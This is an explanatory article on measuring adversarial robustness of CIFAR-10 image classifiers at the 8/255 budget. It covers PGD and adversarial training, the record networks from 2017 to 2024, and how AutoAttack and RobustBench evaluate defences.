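# Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 L-infinity budget, 2017 to 2025

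## What is measured, and the 44 percent result of 2017

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. Image classifiers mostly lack it. An attacker can usually take a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and compute a change, too slight for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a different label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Two groups, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy, described the effect in 2013. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the number of papers on the subject above 3,000.

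Many of these papers report robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Robust accuracy is the share of images a classifier labels correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. An ordinary network scores zero. In June 2017 Aleksander Madry and four colleagues published a training method, and their network now scores 44.04%. The highest credible score since then is 73.71%, from April 2024. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for these scores, listed nothing higher at the start of April 2026.

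### CIFAR-10 and the 8/255 budget

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew CIFAR-10 from a much larger collection called 80 million tiny images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 of these images, and the test set has the other 10,000, with 1,000 from each class. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so an image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

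CIFAR-10 classification is nearly solved for unaltered images, but not for attacked ones. On unaltered images, *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) reported an error of 4.17%, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) put the best accuracy at about 100%.

The attacker works under an exact limit. Write $x$ for the original picture and $\delta$ for the change. The attacker may use any $\delta$ in the set

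$$\Delta=\{\delta\in\mathbb{R}^{3072} : \max_i|\delta_i|\le 8/255\}.$$

The L-infinity norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. In a pixel with red 120, green 60 and blue 250, red can range from 112 to 128, green from 52 to 68, and blue from 242 to 255, where the scale ends. That allows 17 × 17 × 14 = 4,046 whole-number colours for this pixel, all close to the original. The attacker can change all the other 1,023 pixels at the same time, each independently. If each of the picture's 3,072 values had 17 settings, there would be $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, roughly $10^{3780}$, which is too many to check one by one.

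The budget limits the change to each value and sets no separate limit on the total. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by the full 8 shifts the image by $8/255\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$ in Euclidean distance. Croce and colleagues allow only 0.5 on their separate leaderboard for Euclidean attacks. However, an attacker under that rule can move a single value by 127 if they change nothing else, which the L-infinity rule forbids.

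No theory singles out 8/255. Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier work and describe them as small enough that, in principle, the object in the picture stays the same. They add that resistance to such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since an attacker could also shift parts of a picture or recolour it.

The assumption that an attacked picture keeps its original label is only partly true. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test pictures on which their best network failed under attack, and showed the attacked versions to three members of their own team and to the language model GPT-4. They counted a picture as valid if two of the four raters, or one confident human, picked the official label. That left 727 invalid pictures, which showed either no clear object or a convincing object of the wrong class. The panel was small, and the pictures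 came from attacks on an unusually robust network, which tend to fool people more than attacks on ordinary networks do. But the result suggests that the highest achievable score on the benchmark is well below 100%. The average human rater in the study would have scored about 90%, assuming people correctly label every picture that the network got right.

### Robust accuracy and why attacks only bound it from above

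Clean accuracy is the share of the 10,000 unaltered test pictures that a classifier $f$ labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every permitted change:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right].$$

Here $y_i$ is the true label of picture $x_i$, and the bracket is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, a picture counts as 0 if any permitted $\delta$ makes the classifier mislabel it. Leaving the picture unchanged ($\delta=0$) is permitted, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Each picture counts for 0.01 percentage points, so a score of 44.04% corresponds to 4,404 pictures.

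The definition assumes an attacker who knows the classifier completely, weights included. Researchers call this the white-box setting.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because the classifier must withstand every permitted change to a picture. One harmful $\delta$ shows that it fails on that picture, but an evaluator who finds none can't be sure it is robust there, because a better search might succeed. Suppose a classifier withstands every permitted change on 40 pictures out of 100, and a weak attack breaks 30 of the other 60, so the evaluator records 70%. A stronger attack that breaks 55 would lower the record to 45%, and only a perfect attack would lower it to 40%. Any attack therefore gives an upper bound on the true figure. Further attacks can lower the bound but not raise it, provided the evaluator keeps counting the pictures already broken.

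Perfect attacks are out of reach for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so every known method requires a search that can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Certification methods prove for some pictures that no permitted change alters the label, and the share of such pictures is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Attacks give an upper bound. For one small network on RobustBench, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, the lower bound is 32.24% and the upper bound is 32.64%, a gap of 40 pictures. The network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For networks not trained with certification in mind, the provable figure is often far below the true one, so Croce and colleagues rank networks by attacks alone.

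An attack can only overestimate a network's robust accuracy, so a high score can come from a robust classifier or from a poor attack. RobustBench therefore lists two figures for each network. The first is its accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks published in 2020. The second is its "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest figure that any accepted evaluation has found. The "best known" figure is the safer basis for comparison.

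### Projected gradient descent

The standard tool for finding a harmful $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are variants of it.

A classifier in training has a loss function $L$, a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the loss small. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to make the loss large. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss.)

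For a very small change the loss behaves almost linearly. With $g_i$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the $i$-th pixel value,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

If each $\delta_i$ must lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$, and the loss then rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Such slight changes do so much damage because their effects add up. Suppose the derivatives average 0.1 in size. Changing any one value has little effect, but changing all 3,072 raises the loss by about 0.031 × 307 ≈ 9.6. With the usual cross-entropy loss, that rise takes the probability of the correct label from near certainty to about one in 15,000.

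Ian Goodfellow and colleagues turned the idea into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every value by the full budget at once. Over the whole width of the budget, though, the loss of a real network bends, and the signs at the starting point are a poor guide to the signs further out. PGD takes several smaller steps and computes the derivatives again before each one:

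$$\delta^{t}=\operatorname{proj}_{\Delta}\!\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The attacker starts from a random perturbation $\delta^0$, with each of its 3,072 entries between −8/255 and 8/255. A forward pass through the network gives the loss on the altered picture, and a backward pass gives the derivative of that loss with respect to every pixel value. The attacker keeps only the signs of the derivatives and moves each value by the step size $\alpha$, up where the derivative is positive and down where it is negative. The projection step, which for this budget is clipping, then returns any value more than 8/255 from its original to the edge of the allowed range. Implementations also keep every value within the valid pixel range. The attacker then repeats these steps from the new $\delta$.

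The random start might move a red value from its original 120 to 123. Three steps of 2/255 with a positive derivative would then take it to 125, 127 and 129, but 129 is nine away from 120, so the projection returns it to 128. By the next step the other 3,071 values have also moved, and the derivative for this one may have turned negative, in which case it goes down to 126.

An attacker can make PGD stronger by using more computation. More steps help up to a point. Seven steps of 2/255 cover only 14/255, so a pixel value that starts at the bottom of its allowed range cannot reach the top, 16/255 away, but ten steps can cross the range. Evaluators also run the attack from several random starts and count a picture as misclassified if any run succeeds. They may replace the cross-entropy loss, often with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which directly compares the network's score for the correct class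 with its highest score for any wrong class.

Normal training offers no protection. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi, Xu and colleagues trained a network in the usual way to a clean accuracy of 95.01%. Its robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack was 0.00%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Ordinary training seeks weights that make the loss small on the pictures as they are. A defender can instead seek weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

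$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker picks the most harmful $\delta$ for each picture. In the outer minimization, the defender picks one set of weights to use against all those attacks. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

Nobody can solve this min-max problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates a solution by running PGD inside the training loop. For each batch, the program runs the attack against the network's current weights, replaces the original images with the attacked ones, keeps the correct labels, and takes one gradient step on the weights. That step changes the weights, so the next batch needs new attacks.

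A theorem of John Danskin partly justifies the procedure. If the loss is smooth and the attacker has found the exact maximum, a gradient step computed at the worst-case picture also lowers the worst-case loss. PGD does not find an exact maximum, and common networks are not smooth everywhere, so the support for the method is largely experimental. Madry's group ran PGD on the same pictures from many random starts and found that the runs ended at similar loss values. They took this as a sign that gradient-based attacks could do little better, but the result does not rule out stronger attacks that search in a different way.

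Networks trained on one-step FGSM examples resist one-step attacks but remain vulnerable to PGD, as Shafahi and colleagues recount from earlier work. Adversarial training therefore uses a multi-step inner attack, which takes more compute.

Estimates of how much computation adversarial training adds depend on how the work is counted. Shafahi and colleagues reason that each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, about the same work as one weight update, and that the update itself must still be done afterward. Training with $K$ attack steps then takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as normal training, or eleven times as much for ten steps.

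Bartoldson and colleagues counted more finely, in units of one forward pass. A normal training step takes 3 units, 1 for the forward pass and 2 for the backward pass. An attack step takes only 2, because it needs derivatives for the image but not for the weights, which halves the backward pass. Ten attack steps take 20 units, and one extra pass over the unaltered image brings the count to 21. The weight update takes another 6 units rather than the normal 3 because they use the TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image. The total is 27 units, nine times that of a normal training step.

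Shafahi and colleagues report measured training times on CIFAR-10 of 780 minutes for normal training and 5,418 minutes, almost four days, for adversarial training with seven steps. The ratio is 6.9, which lies between the $K+1$ rule's prediction of 8 and the finer count's 17/3, or about 5.7, for seven steps without TRADES.

"Free" adversarial training shortens training by using each backward pass both to update the weights and to compute the next change to the image. It repeats each batch several times in a row so that the change can build up, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the whole training set. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes and reached 46.82% against 20-step PGD, slightly better than the 45.84% of the seven-step network. The order reverses under stronger attacks, and RobustBench now lists a network trained with the free method at 41.47%, below the Madry network's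 44.04%.

### The Madry network

Madry, Aleksandar Makelov, Ludwig Schmidt, Dimitris Tsipras and Adrian Vladu posted *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* on 19 June 2017. Goodfellow and colleagues had already mixed FGSM adversarial examples into the training data. The 2017 paper made the min-max objective the explicit goal and put a multi-step PGD attack inside the training loop.

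For CIFAR-10 the group used a WideResNet, a design that Zagoruyko and Komodakis had introduced a year earlier. A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input, so that block $l$ computes $x_{l+1}=x_l+F(x_l)$. Earlier residual networks were thin and very deep, with up to a thousand layers. Zagoruyko and Komodakis used far fewer layers with many more channels (parallel maps of features) in each, and found that these wider networks were more accurate and faster to train.

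The name WRN-$d$-$w$ gives the depth $d$ and the width factor $w$. After a first convolution, the network has three groups of blocks with $16w$, $32w$ and $64w$ channels, which operate on 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 feature maps. Each block has two convolutions, and with $N$ blocks per group the depth is $d=6N+4$ (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019). The parameter count grows linearly with depth and quadratically with width. A WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters, and a WRN-70-16, a size that recurs among the later records, has 267 million.

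The 2017 network has two names in the literature. *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes it as derived from a "w32-10 wide" model, with five residual units, and Shafahi and colleagues accordingly call it Wide-Resnet 32-10. But five units per group give a depth of 6 × 5 + 4 = 34, and RobustBench lists the same design as WRN-34-10.

During training, the inner attack took seven PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start, within the budget of 8/255. The group reported 87.3% clean accuracy, and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack with full access to the weights. Two years later, Shafahi and colleagues tested the group's public network and got 87.25% and 45.84%. When they raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 100, robust accuracy fell only to 45.29%, so the original test had used enough steps.

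In July 2017 the group also opened a contest to attack a second network. It published the training code and architecture, kept the weights secret, and asked for altered copies of the test set. Without the weights, attackers had to compute adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they also fooled the secret one. The group's best such attack used a public network adversarially trained in the same way, and reduced the secret network's accuracy to 63.39%. FGSM examples computed on a normally trained network reduced it only to 85.23%.

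On 10 December 2017 the group released the weights. Run directly on the network, 20-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 47.04%, while the one-step FGSM attack reduced it only to 55.55%. The network had not changed since the summer, so knowledge of the weights accounts for the 16-point drop from 63.39% to 47.04%. A benchmark meant to measure the classifier rather than the secrecy around it therefore assumes a white-box attacker.

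RobustBench now lists 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy for the Madry paper. The clean figure is slightly below the public network's 87.25%, so the entry is probably for the contest network, which used the same recipe. The robust figure is lower than any the group reported because later attacks are stronger.

A clean accuracy of 87.14% means 8,714 correct answers on the unaltered test set, and an attacker can turn 4,310 of them into errors. A normally trained network has 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and raised robust accuracy by 44. All the later gains in robust accuracy through 2024 add up to 29.67 points.

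### Three kinds of training data and ten records

Later networks differ from the Madry network in size, training method and training images. Anyone who compares methods without accounting for the images will credit a method with gains that came from the data.

The Madry network and the network that Zhang and colleagues trained with the TRADES loss in 2019 were both trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The highest RobustBench score for a network trained on this data alone is 58.09%.

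Others add real photographs from outside the CIFAR-10 training set. The usual source is a set that Carmon and colleagues assembled in 2019 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 also came from, so the added pictures look much like the test pictures. This group includes the networks of Hendrycks and colleagues (who trained on other photographs first and then adapted the network to CIFAR-10), Wu and colleagues (who perturbed the weights as well as the pictures during training), Gowal and colleagues, and Rebuffi and colleagues. Croce and colleagues mark such entries on the leaderboard because extra data gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. The best such entry that uses no generated images has a robust accuracy of 66.56%.

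Generated images come from a generative model, a network trained on existing pictures to produce similar new ones. Such a model can supply as many images as the defender has the computing power to train on. Wang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues each used 50 million for their record networks, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million. Training still includes some real pictures; Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, used one CIFAR-10 picture for every seven generated ones. RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data, but a note beside the entry gives their number. The usual justification is that the generator learned only from CIFAR-10's training pictures, so the method adds no new photographs, although it takes a great deal of additional computation.

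The table lists every network that raised the record, as measured by its best known robust accuracy. The month is when the work was first posted publicly.

| First posted | Work | Network | Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Madry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 alone | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| January 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 alone | 84.92% | 53.08% |
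| January 2019 | Hendrycks and colleagues (pre-training) | WRN-28-10 | Extra real images | 87.11% | 54.92% |
| May 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Extra real images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| April 2020 | Wu and colleagues (weight perturbation) | WRN-28-10 | Extra real images | 88.25% | 60.04% |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | Extra real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | Extra real images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
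| February 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | Generated images (50 million) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| August 2023 | Peng and colleagues | RaWRN-70-16, a modified WRN | Generated images (50 million) | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| April 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | Generated images (300 million) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The dates here are often earlier than those on the leaderboard, which for most entries gives the conference where the paper later appeared. The leaderboard lists the Madry paper under 2018, for instance. The two papers from January 2019 came out within days of each other, TRADES first.

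The TRADES figure is slightly high because its test used a budget of 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The table also leaves out a WRN-34-15 from *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that may have held the record very briefly. Its 60.65% is just above the 60.04% of April 2020, but the network dates from October 2020, the same month Gowal and colleagues reached 65.87%.

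## How robust accuracy is re-measured: AutoAttack and RobustBench

The Madry network scored 47.04% under the 20-step PGD attack that its makers ran in December 2017, and the same network scored 44.04% under AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, as a minimum test for every new defence. The paper lists 47.04% as the figure originally reported, which confirms that the leaderboard entry is the contest network.

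When Madry and colleagues released that network's weights, they also opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks on it, which researchers used to compare new attacks. By 2021, new attacks had little left to gain on the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues report that the best attack led the second-best by 0.03 points and the second-best led the third by 0.04, or three and four images. They also warned that most people who designed attacks tested them on the Madry and TRADES networks, so an attack could end up tuned to those two and do worse on others.

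### What a PGD score depends on

A PGD evaluation has four settings: step size, number of steps, number of random restarts and loss. A poor choice of any of them inflates the measured robust accuracy. Croce and Hein measured the effect by running PGD on the Madry network with 100 steps and five restarts, varying only the step size and the loss.

| Step size | Cross-entropy loss | Carlini–Wagner loss |
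|---|---|---|
| 0.8/255 | 44.93% | 45.98% |
| 2/255 | 44.83% | 45.82% |
| 16/255 | 46.46% | 47.47% |

The most and least favourable step sizes differ by 2.64 points, or 264 images, although both attacks do the same amount of computation. The largest step, 16/255, does worst because it spans the full permitted range. After clipping, every pixel value sits at one end of that range, so the attack can't test values in between. Very small steps may not cross the range in a short run.

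No single step size is reliable for every network. For a 2019 network trained with feature scattering, robust accuracy under cross-entropy PGD was 67.38% with the smallest of the three steps and 57.31% with the largest, the reverse of the order above.

Running the attack for longer doesn't make up for a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes and found that the loss levelled off after a few iterations, except with extremely small steps, which gave no better final result. They conclude that the number of steps in a paper's evaluation is a poor guide to the strength of the attack. The contest network's 47.04% came from 20 steps in a single setting, so we can't tell from that figure how much lower it would have been with a better setting.

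Restarts help the attack a little on this network. The automatic version of PGD described below, run once with cross-entropy loss, reduces robust accuracy to 44.75%. Five restarts reduce it to 44.56%, which means the attack fools 19 more of the 10,000 test images.

The choice of loss can matter far more, depending on the network. Across the 43 L-infinity networks in the study, the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. The ranking is reversed on the Madry network, as the table shows, so an evaluator can't rely on the same loss for every network.

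### The step-size rule in Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein address the step-size problem with Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.

Each update first computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes in part of the previous move. With $P$ for the projection back into the permitted range and $\eta$ for the step size,

$$z^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big),$$

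$$x^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big).$$

The step size starts at 16/255, twice the budget, so that the attack first explores the whole permitted region. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was left unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far to search more finely around the most promising point.

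The checkpoints get closer together during the run. For AutoAttack's 100 iterations, the published rule puts them at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. An attack that halves its step size at each of the first four is down to 1/255 by iteration 70, but the step size stays large on networks where large steps keep working.

APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Most of the exceptions were networks on which the extreme step size of 16/255 did best. Croce and Hein suspect that those defences distort the loss so much that an almost random search works better than careful ascent.

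### Why cross-entropy can vanish, and the difference-of-logits ratio

A better step size is no use if the gradient is zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class, written $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$ on CIFAR-10. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For a picture whose true class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient with respect to the picture is

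$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the network is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is nearly 1 and every other $p_i$ is nearly 0, so every term is tiny. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so small values do no harm unless they are too small to represent in single precision, which sometimes happens.

If the correct logit leads each of the others by 12, the others have probabilities of about $6\times10^{-6}$, which single precision can represent. Multiplying all ten logits by 10 doesn't change how the network labels any picture, but it increases the lead to 120 and reduces those probabilities to about $10^{-52}$, which single precision rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes exactly zero, and PGD cannot change the image. This is a form of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial images exist.

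For a 2019 network by Atzmon and colleagues, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. When Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, the same PGD attack became far more effective.

The Carlini–Wagner loss, $\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$, skips the softmax and so avoids this particular failure, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depends only on the things that decide the label. Their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) is

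$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-z_y}{s_1-s_3},$$

where $w$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Take a correctly classified picture whose three largest logits are 5, 3 and 1. The loss is (3−5)/(5−1) = −0.5. Multiply the logits by 10 and it is −20/40, again −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit changes nothing either. For a correctly classified picture the value lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when some wrong class has overtaken the right one.

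AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the picture towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{s_1-\tfrac12(s_3+s_4)}.$$

Here $s_4$ is the fourth-largest logit. With the old denominator, if the target were the third-ranked class, the numerator and denominator would be equal in size and the loss would be stuck at −1. The new denominator prevents this. On the Madry network, untargeted APGD with the DLR loss leaves 46.03% robust accuracy, making it a weaker attack than APGD with cross-entropy, but attacking nine target classes in turn leaves 44.28%. Croce and Hein compared the targeted and untargeted versions on 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection), and the targeted version was stronger on 35 of them.

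### FAB, Square Attack and the worst-case rule

AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy loss and then with the targeted DLR loss against nine classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Its other two attacks don't use APGD.

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that gets a picture misclassified, whereas PGD searches for the most damaging change within the budget. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the picture, moves towards it, and repeats. The attack succeeds if the resulting change is within 8/255. AutoAttack again uses nine targets, with 100 iterations each.

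Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes to the picture and keeps a change only if the network's output scores get worse for the correct class. The limit is 5,000 tries per picture. On most networks it is much weaker than the gradient-based attacks, but spoiling a network's gradients does not stop it.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks in AutoAttack. The combined robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and it is usually lower because different attacks succeed on different images.

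| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |

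The TRADES and Atzmon networks were tested at a slightly smaller budget, 0.031. In the first three rows, targeted APGD alone breaks nearly all the images that the four attacks break together. The other three attacks add 24 images on the Madry network, two on the TRADES network and one on Carmon's. The last row shows why it helps to use different attacks. Cross-entropy APGD lowered that network's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while each of the other three attacks lowered it to below 48%.

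Targeted APGD was at most 12 points behind the best single attack on any network in the study. Cross-entropy APGD was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. Targeted APGD is therefore the best choice for anyone who can run only one attack, but a 12-point error is larger than most of the advances in the record table.

AutoAttack takes a lot of computing time. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted up to 9,727 forward and backward passes for a single picture, 5,000 of them for Square Attack. RobustBench saves some time by running the attacks in sequence and dropping each picture as soon as one attack succeeds on it. This doesn't change the final score, and it means weak networks are quicker to test than strong ones. A WRN-28-10 with a robust accuracy of 62.82% still took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor, according to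 Croce and colleagues. They repeated the test with four random seeds and got a standard deviation of 0.016 points, under two pictures, so randomness in the attacks barely affects a score.

### Forty-nine published networks, re-evaluated

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic networks from then-recent defence papers, training a network from the published code when they could not get the original. The networks cover several image datasets and perturbation budgets. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight.

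The one exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, published at 52.81% and re-measured at 52.84%. The published figure came from PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or 36,000 steps per image, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

Twenty-eight of the networks are CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 or 0.031, and their results fall into two groups. Ten lost between 11.5 and 40 points. The other 18 lost at most 5.74 points, with a median of about three, which is also what the Madry network lost. A drop of three points is expected when a robust network was first tested with a reasonable PGD attack, while a drop of 30 means that the original attack hardly worked. Some published scores came from only part of the test set, which makes the smaller differences slightly less precise but can't explain the large ones.

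The paper also covers defences with a random component, whose prediction for the same image can change between runs. For these defences, the attack averages 20 gradient computations before each step to reduce the noise. All nine published scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### What RobustBench admits, flags and lists

RobustBench, which Croce and Hein started with a larger group later in 2020, turned this one-off study into a continuing service. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted networks themselves. Each network must come with a public paper, and its makers must share the trained weights with the maintainers but need not publish them. An entry without weights can be listed temporarily if its makers have run AutoAttack, but the maintainers mark it "unverified" and may remove it.

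Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier, on the ground that such designs mostly make attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust:

- Classifiers whose gradient with respect to the picture is zero nearly everywhere, for example because they first round the pixel values to a few levels. Gradient-based attacks get no direction from them.
- Classifiers with a random component. Their scores vary between runs, and even the definition of robust accuracy has to change.
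- Classifiers that solve an optimization problem each time they label a picture. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

The group admits that its rules might exclude a defence that works, and may discourage people from developing such designs. It preferred a reliable list to a complete one, and promised to relax the rules if someone finds a standard way to test the excluded designs.

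Networks that pass the rules can still mislead AutoAttack, so the program gives a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points. Square Attack has far less information to work with than the gradient-based attacks, so if it breaks many pictures that they missed, something is probably wrong with the gradients. The group introduced the warning after Square Attack took more than 10 points off the score that the gradient-based attacks had left for a network with an unusual activation function. In the April 2026 copy, the flag column reads "Unknown" for the Madry network and many other early entries, most likely because the maintainers tested them before the warning existed.

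RobustBench ranks models by their best-known robust accuracy, which can include results from attacks designed for a particular defence, rather than by their AutoAttack accuracy. A modified version of the record network has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a better-suited attack reduced this to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%.

The two columns differ for 16 of the 99 entries. Five of those entries are networks with unusual parts, such as an added operator, a mixture of two classifiers or a layer that solves a differential equation, and their columns differ by 0.37 to 11.10 points. If a defence departs from plain adversarial training, its AutoAttack score is weak evidence of robustness until the defence has also been tested with an attack designed for it.

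### How tight AutoAttack is for ordinary networks

The remaining 11 entries with two different figures are ordinary adversarially trained networks, mostly WideResNets. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, who trained them, had added MultiTargeted, an attack that runs PGD towards each wrong class in turn. It lowered ten of the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 points and the other, for a small PreActResNet-18, by 0.13. For example, the 2021 record network went from 66.58% to 66.56%, a WRN-106-16 from 64.64% to 64.58%, and a WRN-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone from 57.20% to 57.14%.

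Those attacks are closely related to APGD, though, and could miss the same adversarial examples. Better evidence would come from a network whose true robust accuracy is known, or nearly so. Croce and Hein had such a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a proof that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. AutoAttack gave 93.96%, which is at most 0.64 points too high. Proofs that tight don't exist for the large CIFAR-10 networks, so the only check is to keep attacking them.

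MALT, a 2024 attack by Melamed and colleagues, changes how targeted attacks choose their targets. AutoAttack picks the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT divides the gap between each class's logit and the top logit by how fast a change to the image can close that gap, then attacks the nine classes with the smallest ratios. On two ImageNet images where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded by targeting classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. It beat AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with about a fifth of the computation. It offers little advantage on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack already tries every wrong class.

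*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test of the top CIFAR-10 models. Its probability margin attack (PMA) increases the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. The first 25 steps use only one of these two probabilities, and the other 75 use both. On ten leading RobustBench networks, a single run came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy in about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. PMA followed by targeted APGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack on all ten, in a quarter of the time.

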